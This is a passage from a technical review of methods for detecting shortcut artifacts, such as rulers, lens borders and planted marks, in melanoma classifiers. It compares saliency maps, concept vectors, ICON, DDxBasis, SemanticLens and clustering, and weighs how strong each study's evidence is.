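Attia and Mukherjee report an apparent detection of an artifact in real dermoscopic images. They trained a melanoma classifier on HAM10000, which is also ISIC 2018's training set, and computed maps with GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. Many of the photographs have a ruler in the upper right corner. They write that GradCAM++ "consistently highlights" the ruler because the method responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges.

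Attia and Mukherjee may be right about the edges, but the classifier may also have learned the ruler as a shortcut. They don't report the share of ruler images in which the highlight appears or compare the classifier with one known to ignore rulers.

To keep the ruler from distorting their outlines of the lesion, Attia and Mukherjee set the saliency to zero in the top-right corner of each map, an area 30% of the image's height and 40% of its width, or 12% of the image. This removes an error if the map highlighted the ruler because of its edges, but if the classifier was using the ruler, it hides evidence of a shortcut and makes the classifier seem to rely on the lesion more than it does.

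Two of their other tests are related to this question but don't answer it. They recomputed maps after adding faint noise to the image and treated maps that changed a lot as unreliable. A map that highlights a ruler because of its edges would probably pass this test, since faint noise doesn't move the edges. They also replaced the skin around 150 lesions with synthetic skin in six tones, which changed the original classifier's diagnosis in 19.8% of cases. This replaced everything outside the estimated lesion area at once, including any ruler there, so the result shows only that the classifier relies on the surroundings in general.

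A clean-model control would show whether GradCAM++ highlights the ruler because the classifier uses it or because of the ruler's edges. Paired tests would first have to confirm that a classifier trained with rulers pasted onto melanomas used them and that a clean one didn't. If GradCAM++ still highlighted the ruler equally often for both, the edges would explain the highlighting. Estimating hit and false-alarm rates would require several classifiers of each kind.

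None of the saliency studies described here reports, for ISIC images, the hit rate of Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or SHAP for a planted ruler, ink stain, patch or lens border, or the false-alarm rate on clean skin classifiers. They also don't report the lowest planting rate at which a map begins to show the mark. Pfau and colleagues used clinical photographs with ink already in them, and Attia and Mukherjee used naturally occurring rulers and had no clean model. Rane and colleagues' ten lens classifiers would be a good place to start because they need no new training, but only one of the ten is clean.

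## Do scores for named concepts track reliance, or only correlation?

Linear probes and concept vectors can score an artifact highly when the model doesn't use it, because the artifact is correlated with something the model does use. Rane and colleagues designed their method, ICON, to avoid this. On their lens classifiers, ICON's score for the lens rose with the model's reliance on it, and its scores for artifacts absent from training stayed near zero. But they tested only one network per planting rate, and ICON's way of handling correlated variables could hide a weak shortcut.

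These errors matter because people act on concept scores, as participants in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study did when they rejected the model with the planted artifact. A method that scores an unused artifact as highly as one the model relies on would lead people to reject a good model.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A linear probe predicts a concept from a layer's activations:

probability of "ruler" = σ(w · a + b),

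where a is the list of activations for one image, w and b are fitted to labelled images, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new images, the concept is decodable from that layer. The model uses the concept only if changing it changes the prediction.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each image. The number a₁ grows with irregular pigment, and a₂ grows with the dark ticks of a ruler. The rest of the network computes

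melanoma score = 2a₁.

A probe can predict "ruler" perfectly from a₂, but adding a ruler leaves the score unchanged because a₂ isn't in the formula. Real networks probably contain many features they don't use. They usually start from features learned on everyday photographs, and their edge detectors respond to ruler ticks whether or not later layers use the response. Rane and colleagues cite work by Elazar and colleagues, who erased decodable properties from a network's activations and often found that the predictions stayed the same.

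A probe can decode an artifact from a layer that doesn't respond to it. For example, a network might recognise every melanoma and ignore lenses. If the auditing dataset has lenses in 90% of melanomas and in no other images, a probe can predict "lens" whenever the network's output indicates melanoma. With ISIC 2019's share of melanomas, this rule has a kappa of 0.94, close to perfect agreement. If only 10% of melanomas have a lens, its kappa is 0.15. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the auditing dataset.

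### Two ways to find a concept's direction

Concept activation vectors should be less prone to this error, because TCAV combines the vector with the gradient of the melanoma score. In the two-number example, the gradient is (2, 0). If the vector for "ruler" is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which correctly shows that rulers have no effect on the score. But this works only if the vector points in the direction a ruler moves the activations.

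The classic CAV is the weight vector w of a linear classifier, so it points in the direction that best separates images with the concept from images without it. This can differ from the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a ruler raises only the first, while hair raises both by the same varying amount. A classifier can detect rulers most reliably by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels out the hair, so the classic CAV points along (1, −1). If the melanoma score depends only on the second activation and increases with it, the sensitivity is negative for every image. TCAV is then 0, which rescaling turns into the maximum importance of 1, although a ruler has no effect on the score.

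Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose the signal CAV, which they call a pattern-CAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is a difference of averages:

signal CAV = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it.

If hair is equally common in both groups, its effect cancels out of the difference. The signal CAV in the example is then (1, 0), and the sensitivity is correctly zero. Pahde and colleagues simulated a similar case with a model built to ignore the concept, and rotated the direction of the unrelated variation. The classic CAV's sensitivity changed with the angle, while the signal CAV's stayed at zero.

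They also tested the vectors on ISIC 2019, after planting timestamps in 1% of melanomas. They had each test image with and without its timestamp, so they found the true direction by subtracting one set of activations from the other. The signal CAV was closer to that direction than the classic CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. The classic CAV was better at separating the two groups of images, so high classification accuracy, which papers often cite as a sign of a good CAV, doesn't show that the vector points in the right direction.

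The researchers also tested whether the vectors matched a direction that the networks used, by fine-tuning each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the vector. The original ResNet-18 was 84% accurate on unmarked images and 54% accurate when every test image had a timestamp. Penalising a classic CAV raised accuracy on the timestamped images to 59%, and penalising the signal CAV raised it to 73%. For EfficientNet-B0, the signal CAV added 6 percentage points and the same type of classic CAV added none.

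This is good evidence that the signal CAV captures more of what these networks use. However, the ResNet-18's accuracy on unmarked images fell to 76% with the signal CAV, compared with 82% with the classic CAV. The timestamps appeared only on melanomas, so the signal CAV may also have included some real evidence of disease, which the penalty then suppressed.

Pahde and colleagues tested TCAV scores on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in which one body part defines each of ten classes and the other parts vary at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. Scores from signal CAVs were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks, but scores from classic CAVs were closer to 0.5 for two of them. The test included only concepts that the networks had to use, so it measures how often TCAV detects a used concept but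 not how often it falsely flags an unused one.

The signal CAV can still falsely indicate reliance on an artifact that is correlated with the diagnosis. For example, rulers might appear more often beside melanomas in the data for the earlier network, whose melanoma score is 2a₁. If the average activations are (0.7, 1) with a ruler and (0.2, 0) without one, the signal CAV is (0.5, 1). The melanoma score's sensitivity along this CAV is 1 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 even though the network ignores the ruler. Comparing melanomas with a ruler to melanomas without one would remove most of this error. Pahde and colleagues did the equivalent in their simulation by taking both groups from the same class.

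### Entangled concepts and conflicting layers

Two concepts are entangled when the vector for one also represents the other. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on TCAV in *Explaining Explainability*, using Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. They trained networks to recognise striped triangles. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" got high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also got a high score.

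Nicolson and colleagues conclude that this score is misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, whatever its colour. The network therefore doesn't need red, but it may still use it. If every red shape is a triangle, the network can treat red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Testing it on a red striped square would show whether it does this, much as a reversed test set shows whether a classifier relies on a planted artifact.

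One recommended check for entanglement is to measure the angle between concept vectors. The more often "red" and "triangle" occurred together in training, the more similar their vectors became, and when they always occurred together, the vectors were almost identical.

Researchers can also separate correlated concepts by making their vectors perpendicular to each other. Rane and colleagues describe an example from Erogullari and colleagues, who use this method, involving CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Beards and neckties appear in CelebA almost exclusively on men, so their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair such as moustaches.

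For skin lesions, making the ruler's vector perpendicular to the vectors for hair and ink could keep their effects out of the ruler's score. But making it perpendicular to the direction for melanoma would be a mistake. When a network relies on a ruler, the ruler shifts activations near the output towards melanoma, and the correction would remove that shift from the score.

The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. In Elements, TCAV indicated that a cross counted in favour of a class in one layer and against it in the next, although linear classifiers could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer. To measure such conflicts, Nicolson and colleagues use

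layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers with TCAV above the random baseline − 0.5)|.

A value of 1 means all layers agree on the direction of the effect, and 0 means they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Researchers who test different layers could therefore get opposite answers.

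A vector can also encode position. If all the example images show a ruler in the upper right corner, as many HAM10000 photographs do, the vector may represent "ruler in the upper right corner" and miss rulers elsewhere. Researchers can check this in a convolutional network by arranging the vector's values on the layer's spatial grid and looking for areas where the values are close to zero.

Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019 images, reaching an AUC of 0.91, and applied their checks to it. For each concept, they used 70 example images from another dermoscopic dataset, derm7pt, and 30 random sets of comparison images. Classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80% to 90% accurate. For clinical signs, such as irregular streaks, accuracy was 50% to 65% with random comparison images and 60% to 75% when the comparison images were known to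 lack the sign.

Changing the comparison images also substantially changed what the vectors represented, and entanglement made some explanations uninterpretable. Probes were more accurate for rulers than for the signs that dermatologists look for, so ranking concepts by probe accuracy would put rulers above those signs even if this network ignored rulers.

### TCAV over eleven shortcut rates

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested whether concept scores fall when a model stops relying on real features and uses a planted cue instead. They used CelebA and COCO-Stuff, which shows everyday objects and scenes. Neither is a skin-image dataset. They added a solid block of colour, with a different colour for each class, to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and trained one classifier at each rate.

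They averaged the absolute scores for 26 real concepts in CelebA, such as blond hair, and 103 in COCO-Stuff, but didn't score the coloured block itself. They then correlated this average with the accuracy gap between clean and marked test images. The gap's sign is set so that a positive correlation means real concepts score lower as reliance on the block grows. TCAV's correlation was 0.27 for CelebA and −0.42 for COCO-Stuff, and neither differed significantly from zero. The text mentions four shortcut rates at one point, but the reported p-values are consistent with eleven.

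TCAV's poor result is unsurprising. TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so its score can stay the same when a network's reliance on blond hair falls to a tenth of what it was.

Tokas and colleagues' own method, also called Hide and Seek, did much better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. It uses a separate vision-language model to find a concept in an image, masks that region, and measures how far the classifier's predicted probability falls. This is close to a paired test, so it isn't surprising that the scores follow reliance. Two versions of another approach, which trains a simple concept-based model to imitate the classifier, had positive correlations on CelebA and negative ones on COCO-Stuff.

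Hide and Seek relies on masking a region, so it can't score a colour cast. The experiment also did not test any method on the planted block, so it gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate for an artifact.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

Probes and CAVs score each concept separately, which is why correlated concepts can get credit for the same activations. ICON scores all the named concepts together with the diagnoses. Let H be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per unit of the layer, and let C be a table with one column for each artifact and diagnosis. After putting every column on the same scale, the method has four steps:

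1. Partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the units, Hu, and a weighted sum of the named variables, Cv, that vary together as strongly as possible. Formally, it maximises cov(Hu, Cv), with the weight vectors u and v both fixed at length 1.
2. It subtracts from each table what its own weighted sum explains, then repeats the search on the remainder. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
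3. Each Hu is a pattern of activation. ICON ranks the named variables by their squared weights in the matching Cv and adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts the pattern. Each variable gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.
4. It converts these credits into shares of the whole layer's variance and adds them up over all the patterns.

The score for variable k is therefore

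importance(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² × ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H),

where ΔSSᵢₖ is the additional variance in pattern i that k explains, and the vector γᵢ describes how strongly each unit follows that pattern. The scores add up to less than 1, and the rest is the unexplained share, the variance that none of the named variables accounts for.

The order in the third step can matter a lot. For example, a planting rate of 40% produces a correlation of about 0.6 between the lens and melanoma. If the first pattern has a correlation of 0.8 with the lens and 0.6 with melanoma, the lens alone explains 64% of the pattern's variance and melanoma alone explains 36%. Because the lens and melanoma are correlated, together they explain only 66%.

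| Rule for the overlap | Credit to the lens | Credit to melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Lens first, as ICON does here | 64% | 2% |
| Melanoma first | 30% | 36% |
| Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 47% | 19% |

The data can't show which of these divisions is right. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and present their rule as a convention that suits screening, because it gives little credit to a variable that is only correlated with a stronger one. They also note that the weights in v show which variables overlap, so a user can see where the rule made a difference.

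### Three tests with a lens and a timestamp

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with linear probes, classic CAVs and signal CAVs in the last two layers of their VGG-16 networks. Each method's normalised scores add up to 100% across the 18 artifacts and diagnoses, so an equal share would be about 5.6%.

The first test ran all ten models on the same auditing images. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% for the clean model to 43% for the model trained with lenses in 90% of melanomas.

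Both the clean model and the 40% model encode the lens in their early layers, because it is visible in the images. In the clean model the lens signal disappears in the last few layers, while in the 40% model it keeps a large share up to the output. A user who looked only at an early layer could wrongly conclude that the clean model had a lens shortcut. The other three methods showed only small and inconsistent differences between the two models.

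In the second test, they ran the clean model on auditing images in which the lens appeared with melanoma increasingly often. In the third, they scored the timestamp in the 40% model, using images in which it appeared with the lens increasingly often. They expected a score of zero in both tests.

| Method | Lens, as reliance grows | Lens, clean model | Timestamp, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
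| ICON | About 0% to 43% at the output | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Linear probe | Rises before normalisation, mostly between the clean and 10% models | Rises with the correlation, up to 12% | Rises with the correlation |
| Signal CAV | Rises before normalisation, mostly between the clean and 10% models | Stays high and drifts up and down | About 9% |
| Classic CAV | No figure in the text | Stays high and drifts up and down | Between 0.5% and 11% |

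The probe's results follow the pattern in the invented example. The artifact becomes easier to predict from the diagnosis as their correlation grows, even though the network never changes. The classic CAV's score for the timestamp jumped between neighbouring auditing datasets, so a slightly different choice of images could have made the timestamp look either negligible or twice as important as the average variable.

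The signal CAV probably stays at 9% because its timestamp vector also includes the lens's effect, and the 40% model uses the lens. Every image with a timestamp also has a lens, while at most about 6% of the images without a timestamp do. Subtracting the two averages therefore leaves nearly all of the lens's effect in the vector, even at the lowest timestamp rate.

The same problem affects the clean model, because every image with a lens is a melanoma and most images without one aren't. Rane and colleagues define the signal CAV over all auditing images. Comparing melanomas with and without a lens, or lens images with and without a timestamp, might have prevented many of these false alarms. So their results are good evidence against the signal CAV as they used it, but weaker evidence against the method in general.

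### How strong is the evidence for ICON?

Rane and colleagues, who developed ICON, also chose the competing methods and designed the tests. They have released their code, which makes independent checks easier, but they trained the skin lesion networks without fixed random seeds, so repeating the training would give somewhat different models. The skin results come from one architecture and one training run per planting rate, so we can't tell from them how much ICON's score varies between networks trained on the same images.

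Normalisation affects the comparison too. The probe and signal CAV scores for the lens rose with the planting rate before normalisation, but dividing by the total over 18 variables obscured the rise. ICON's advantage in the other two tests doesn't depend on normalisation, because its scores stayed near zero without it and the other methods' scores didn't.

The article doesn't fully specify how the researchers computed the CAV scores at the output. If they had used the raw melanoma score, its gradient there would be the same for every image, so TCAV for a single vector could only be 0 or 1. Rescaling would turn either value into 1, so all 18 variables would get the same 5.6%. The reported scores vary, so the researchers must have done something else, such as using probabilities or averaging over several vectors.

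Even a perfectly accurate ICON score depends on how common the artifact is in the auditing dataset. If an artifact appears in a share q of the images and shifts an output by d standard deviations, it explains roughly

q × (1 − q) × d²

of that output's variance. The 260 natural rulers in this dataset appear in about 1% of the images. A ruler that shifted every output by a full standard deviation would therefore explain only about 1% of the variance. If it shifted only the melanoma output, its share over all nine outputs would be about 0.1%.

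This also weakens the near-zero results for the clean model. On the auditing dataset with the fewest lenses, the named variables explained about 45% of the variance in the clean model's outputs, so a normalised score of 1% corresponds to 0.45% of the total variance. A lens that appears in 1.8% of the images could shift the output for each of those images by half a standard deviation and still score below 1%. Smaller shifts would be detectable in datasets with more lenses, but the lens also overlaps more with melanoma in those datasets, and ICON may assign the overlap to melanoma.

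The researchers never measured whether adding a lens changes the clean model's predictions, so a score near zero may be either correct or a miss. They could make this test more sensitive by pasting the lens onto half the auditing images for each diagnosis, which would maximise q × (1 − q) and remove the lens's correlation with melanoma.

The rule for shared variance could hide a weak shortcut in a similar way. If the correlations in the example above were swapped, so that the pattern correlated more strongly with melanoma than with the lens, ICON would attribute only 2% of the variance to the lens, even though the lens alone could explain 36%. A realistic case is a classifier that relies mainly on the lesion and a little on a ruler. The planting tests don't cover this case well because even their lowest rate creates a stronger correlation than natural rulers have.

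Rane and colleagues tested ICON in ToyBrains, a simulation in which they knew the true importance of every concept. They trained 90 networks on simple generated images and measured error from 0 (exact recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, an ordinary regression measure was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 compared with ICON's 0.15.

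The simulation also tested irrelevant concepts. When their correlation with a concept that influenced the image rose from 0 to 0.6, their importance scores grew 8 to 12 times with linear probes but by at most a fifth with ICON. This is stronger evidence than the skin tests provide because the simulation covers many networks and the ground truth is known.

Two features of the simulation favour ICON, though. First, the simulation defines true importance as a share of a layer's variance, which ICON estimates but probes and CAVs don't. Second, the concepts that influence the images are independent of each other, and the concepts correlated with them are all irrelevant. Assigning the overlap between two concepts to the stronger one therefore never lowers the score of a concept with real influence, as it could if a classifier used both rulers and ink and the two were correlated.

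The researchers also checked ICON's scores against the behaviour of a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, with drinking itself adding almost nothing. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The drop supports ICON's finding that the network relied mainly on sex, but a third of the accuracy above chance remained. The original network may also have used a weaker signal that ICON credited to sex, or the retrained network may have learned that signal only because the easier cue was gone.

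Rane and colleagues recommend using ICON to find concepts the network may rely on and then testing those concepts in other ways, because ICON measures activations without intervening on anything. They also advise including every labelled concept and comparing several layers. Like probes and CAVs, ICON assumes that a layer encodes concepts linearly, so it can underestimate an artifact that the network encodes nonlinearly.

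The unexplained share is meant to indicate such gaps. It was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the clean and 40% models, and at the output it was about 55% for the clean model and 42% for the 40% model. Some of it could come from an artifact missing from the list, and some from listed artifacts that the model encodes nonlinearly. ICON can't separate the two, and it can't identify an artifact that nobody has labelled.

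## Can a method find a planted artifact that nobody has named?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that a method can do this on skin images. Several methods have found rulers, plasters and planted marks without labelled examples of them, but in each experiment the researchers knew what they were looking for. None of the papers reports what the same search finds in clean models.

Someone auditing a real classifier doesn't know whether it relies on rulers, ink or a tint from one clinic's camera, so they can't paste the artifact into test images or score it with a concept method. Saliency maps don't solve this problem, since Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of images without the artifact gave users at most a vague sign that something was wrong.

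An open search also makes false alarms more likely. If each learned feature independently has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11% with 12 features, 76% with 144 and over 99% with 512. Searches of skin classifiers have involved all three feature counts.

### What makes a test blind

A test is blind if neither the searcher nor the method has information that a real auditor would lack. For planted artifacts, that means four things:

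- The searcher doesn't know which mark the experimenter planted, or whether the model has one at all.
- The method runs on ordinary images, without matched pairs that differ only in the mark.
- The searcher fixes any list of candidate names before the experimenter chooses the mark.
- Clean models go through the same search, mixed in with the planted ones.

Four studies come closest to testing this. Huang and colleagues looked for their green dot with DDxBasis, a classifier that divides each diagnosis into a few components. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) searched a melanoma classifier's neurons by typing in descriptions (*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*). Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) clustered explanations and neurons to see which ones stood out (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*). Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) looked for several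 shortcut patterns within one model (*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*).

| Study | Artifact | Planted? | What the searchers knew | Clean models searched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Green dot | Yes | What it looked like and which images had it | No, only their accuracy is reported |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Rulers, plasters, red skin | No | Earlier studies had reported these artifacts | No |
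| Pahde and colleagues | Microscope-like circle; real rulers, plasters and skin markings | Only the circle | All of them, although the clustering used no artifact labels | No |
| Achara and colleagues | Whatever distinguishes two image collections | No mark, but the researchers created the correlation | Which collection each image came from, but not which visible cue gave it away | No, a balanced model served only as a reference |

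### How DDxBasis divides up a diagnosis

DDxBasis starts with the frozen DINOv3 encoder, which cuts an image into 196 squares and processes them in 12 layers. At each layer, 12 units called slots compete for the squares, so each slot ends up with its own region of the image. This gives 144 learned concepts, and nobody specifies what any of them should represent.

For each concept u, the model computes a presence g between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the concept's pattern appears in its region. The score for diagnosis k is

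score(k) = Σᵤ gᵤ × Wᵤₖ + bₖ,

where the weights W are never negative and bₖ is a constant. A concept can therefore only add to a diagnosis's score. It counts against melanoma by adding more to the other diagnoses.

A list of 144 overlapping concepts is too long to read for every decision, so a second stage of training groups them into six axes for skin. Each axis has two ends, and most concepts go almost entirely to one of the 12 ends. If aᵤⱼ is the share of concept u that goes to axis j, the evidence from that axis is

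evidence(j, k) = Σᵤ aᵤⱼ × gᵤ × Wᵤₖ.

Each concept's shares add up to 1, so the evidence from the six axes plus the constant equals the score exactly. The axes therefore cover everything the classifier uses. An auditor might still overlook a planted artifact if its evidence is spread thinly over several axes or shares an axis with real signs of disease.

Training also encourages concepts at opposite ends of an axis to vary in opposite directions among images with the same diagnosis, and it penalises axes that overlap. It pushes each axis to supply, on average, between 8% and 35% of the evidence that decides predictions. The upper limit could be a problem for an artifact that decides most predictions, such as a strong colour cast, because training would spread its evidence across several axes.

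The last step is to name an axis by comparing images near its two ends with a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. Huang and colleagues compare the 10% of training images furthest towards each end. They do this within each diagnosis so that the name describes a feature and not simply "melanoma". They keep a term only if the difference in its scores is statistically significant and appears again in the validation images.

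The standard list for skin has 22 terms, all clinical. The researchers keep only the five terms that the vision-language model, MONET, can recognise reliably: red-blue lacunae, pigment network, ulceration, comedo-like openings and blue-gray ovoid nests. With this list, DDxBasis can't label anything as a ruler, ink or a green dot.

### One end of one axis carries the dot

To find the dot, Huang and colleagues ran the planted model on each image with and without it. They measured how much the dot raised the melanoma score relative to the average score of the other diagnoses, and divided that increase among the axes. One end of one axis accounted for 83% of the increase with the strong dot and 74% with the weak one. An even split among the 12 ends would give each about 8%.

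Grouping the concepts clearly helped. The strongest of the 144 separate concepts carried less than 10% of the dot's evidence, and 12 concepts from all 12 layers were needed to reach 80%. Two training runs also shared few of these concepts. Someone looking through the concepts one by one could easily have missed the dot.

The researchers then removed the axis by fixing its evidence at the training average and recalibrating the scores. The table shows balanced accuracy on the reversed test set.

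| Dot | Before removal | After removal | Gain | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 58.1% | 78.0% | 19.9 points | 84.9% |
| Weak | 75.3% | 80.5% | 5.2 points | 84.9% |

Removing the axis closes about three quarters of the gap to the clean model for the strong dot and just over half of it for the weak one. Removing the best of the other axes lowers accuracy by about a point, so the gain is specific to this axis. Accuracy on images without dots also rises, by 1.6 and 1.2 points, which suggests that the axis carried little useful information about the lesions. These results are strong evidence that DDxBasis had captured most of the shortcut in a single axis.

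This result is much weaker evidence that an auditor would have found the dot, because Huang and colleagues located the axis with image pairs that only someone who knows about the dot can make. They then replaced MONET with a more general vision-language model, MedSigLIP, and gave it a new list of 20 clinical terms, eight artifact terms and dots in six colours. "A green dot" ranked first in all three training runs.

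The five wrong colours are good decoys because they show that MedSigLIP responded to more than the presence of a dot. But the correct answer was on the list, and some name always ranks first. The researchers report MedSigLIP's top-ranked name only for the end they already knew carried the dot. If the same list had produced "ink" or "ruler" for several of the other 11 ends, or for the ends of a clean model, an auditor would have had no reason to pick out the green dot. The agreement between runs adds little evidence, because training ties the runs' axes together. Without that tie, the correlation for the worst-matched skin axis falls from 0.83 to 0.19.

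A blind version would be easy to run, because DDxBasis already displays the most typical images for each end. A person could look through 12 small galleries without knowing what was planted. In the strong setting, one gallery would probably be full of green dots, but a faint tint would be much harder to notice.

DDxBasis also has to be trained as the classifier, with its own layers on top of a frozen encoder, so it can't be used to search a melanoma classifier that a hospital already has.

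### A suspected shortcut that the test cleared

DDxBasis separately checks for real acquisition shortcuts, using each image's metadata instead of a list of terms. Within each diagnosis, it compares the images at the two ends of an axis. It flags the axis if the largest difference is at least half a standard deviation and is in how or where the image was taken, or in some other circumstance unrelated to the disease.

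One of the six skin axes was flagged because surgically removed lesions clustered towards one end and lesions that were only monitored clustered towards the other, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations. Huang and colleagues then cleared the axis because the AUC gap in their reliance test was below their threshold of 0.05.

The flag could arise even if the classifier detects nothing about surgery. Surgeons remove moles that look suspicious, so an axis that measures how suspicious a mole looks will separate removed moles from monitored ones. The vocabulary couldn't have helped here, since it had no term for surgery. MONET named one end of the axis "pigment network", but dermatologists' markings showed slightly more pigment network towards the other end. This was the only error among the five skin names that the researchers could check.

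Across skin, bone marrow and chest images, the check flagged five axes. Two of them, both for the direction from which a chest X-ray was taken, reflected real reliance, with a gap of 0.225. The other three stayed below the threshold. Five axes are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The check also can't find an artifact that nobody recorded, so it would have missed the green dot.

### Searching neurons by description

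SemanticLens works on classifiers that already exist. It has four steps:

1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most and crop them to the part responsible.
2. Run the crops through a CLIP model, which places pictures and phrases in a shared space, and average the results into one vector per neuron.
3. Compare that vector with the vector for a phrase such as "ruler", and subtract its similarity to an empty phrase.
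4. Calculate how much the neuron contributes to each diagnosis.

Dreyer and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on skin images to search the neurons of a VGG-16 trained to separate melanoma from other lesions. They searched for signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil, and for artifacts that earlier studies had reported. They found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. Plasters and red skin contributed strongly to "not melanoma", and rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The results for rulers and plasters match how they occur in the ISIC images.

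The researchers planted nothing in the original training images, so they could not count how many artifacts the method missed. To test whether the neurons accounted for the classifier's behaviour, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer and then added artifacts to clean test images. The classifier remained almost as sensitive to the artifacts as before, and a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Sensitivity fell sharply only after they removed the affected images from the training set, pasted artifacts at random onto the rest, and retrained the classifier.

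The search may have missed other neurons that respond to redness. The direction of the effect is also odd, because if redness counts towards "not melanoma", a red tint should make the classifier better at recognising non-melanoma images. The tint also changes the colour of the lesion, so it may affect the prediction differently from naturally red skin. Finding a neuron with a plausible name therefore doesn't show how the classifier will respond to the artifact, or that removing the neuron will fix that response.

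SemanticLens can also help with artifacts that aren't on the list. It labels neurons that match none of the phrases "unexpected", and a person can then inspect them. Dreyer and colleagues did this for the class "ox" in a classifier of everyday photographs, and found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in that dataset's ox photographs. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to finding an unnamed shortcut.

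A follow-up test used generated pictures that contained no ox. Pictures of only a person, a palm tree or a cart rarely got an ox score as high as pictures of a real ox did. When the pictures showed all three, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of them.

The reported findings for the melanoma classifier all come from the prepared list. Its unexpected neurons might also be harder to inspect, because it is a VGG-16. In the tests on everyday photographs, many neurons in a VGG-16 responded to several unrelated things and so matched no phrase well.

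### Looking for explanations that stand out

Clustering doesn't need a list of phrases. Pahde and colleagues added a black, microscope-like circle to some of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, left the real rulers, plasters and skin markings in place, and trained classifiers on the dataset. They then looked for unusual behaviour among the melanoma images.

Their simplest analysis computes a saliency map for each image and groups similar maps. Images with the planted circle formed their own group because the circle is always in the same part of the picture. Images with rulers were scattered across all the groups because rulers appear in different places. Images with Huang and colleagues' dot would probably be scattered too, since its position is random.

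Grouping images by which neurons contributed to the prediction, regardless of position, worked better: both the circle and the rulers formed groups. Pahde and colleagues also grouped the neurons themselves, by what activates them or by when they contribute. The neurons that stood out responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint. Their examples from these two analyses don't include the planted circle.

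A person still has to judge the results, because the bluish tint could come from a camera or from the blue-white veil that is a real sign of melanoma. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that unusual behaviour can be medically valid but rare.

A more basic problem is that a strong shortcut isn't unusual. If 10% of melanomas have a lens border, the images in which the classifier uses it are a small group that stands out, but if 90% have one, the images without it stand out instead. The researchers saw something similar outside dermatology, where a timestamp planted in gut images and noise planted in heart recordings didn't clearly appear as outliers. They suggest comparing typical explanations for a diagnosis as well as unusual ones.

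The researchers conclude that at least one of their analyses detected every artifact they considered. That is encouraging, but they could recognise the right group when they saw it. An auditor with the same five kinds of plot would have to decide which groups mattered. The study also doesn't report how many suspicious groups the plots would show for a model trained without the circle.

Clustering is probably more useful as a first step. Once a person has recognised a few rulers, a concept vector trained on them can rank the other images by how likely they are to contain one. When Pahde and colleagues did this, the highest-ranked images among those labelled as having no ruler did contain rulers, which earlier annotators had missed.

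### Several shortcuts in one model

A classifier may use dark corners in some images and rulers in others, and a map averaged over the whole dataset can hide both. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) produced one such map per dataset, for faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The 2026 study keeps a separate map for each image and groups the maps into recurring patterns.

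In their skin experiment, Achara and colleagues made diagnosis correlate with image collection. Their training set had 2,000 melanomas and 500 moles from the BCN_20000 collection, and 500 melanomas and 2,000 moles from HAM10000. They compared the audited classifier with one trained on a roughly balanced mix and one trained to predict the collection. For each image, they ranked small squares by saliency in all three models, subtracted what the balanced model's ranking could explain, and looked for squares where the other two still agreed. These squares make up the image's shortcut map.

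The imbalance did affect what the audited classifiers learned. The accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of diagnosis and collection was 38 percentage points for a vision transformer and 25 for a ResNet-50, compared with 14 and 11 after balanced training.

The shortcut maps for skin varied and often overlapped the lesion. They are also harder to read because a square can count as part of the shortcut when both models pay *less* attention to it than expected. Masking the shortcut squares modestly reduced the accuracy difference for the transformer but increased it for the ResNet, so the maps didn't reliably identify an area that could be masked to fix the problem.

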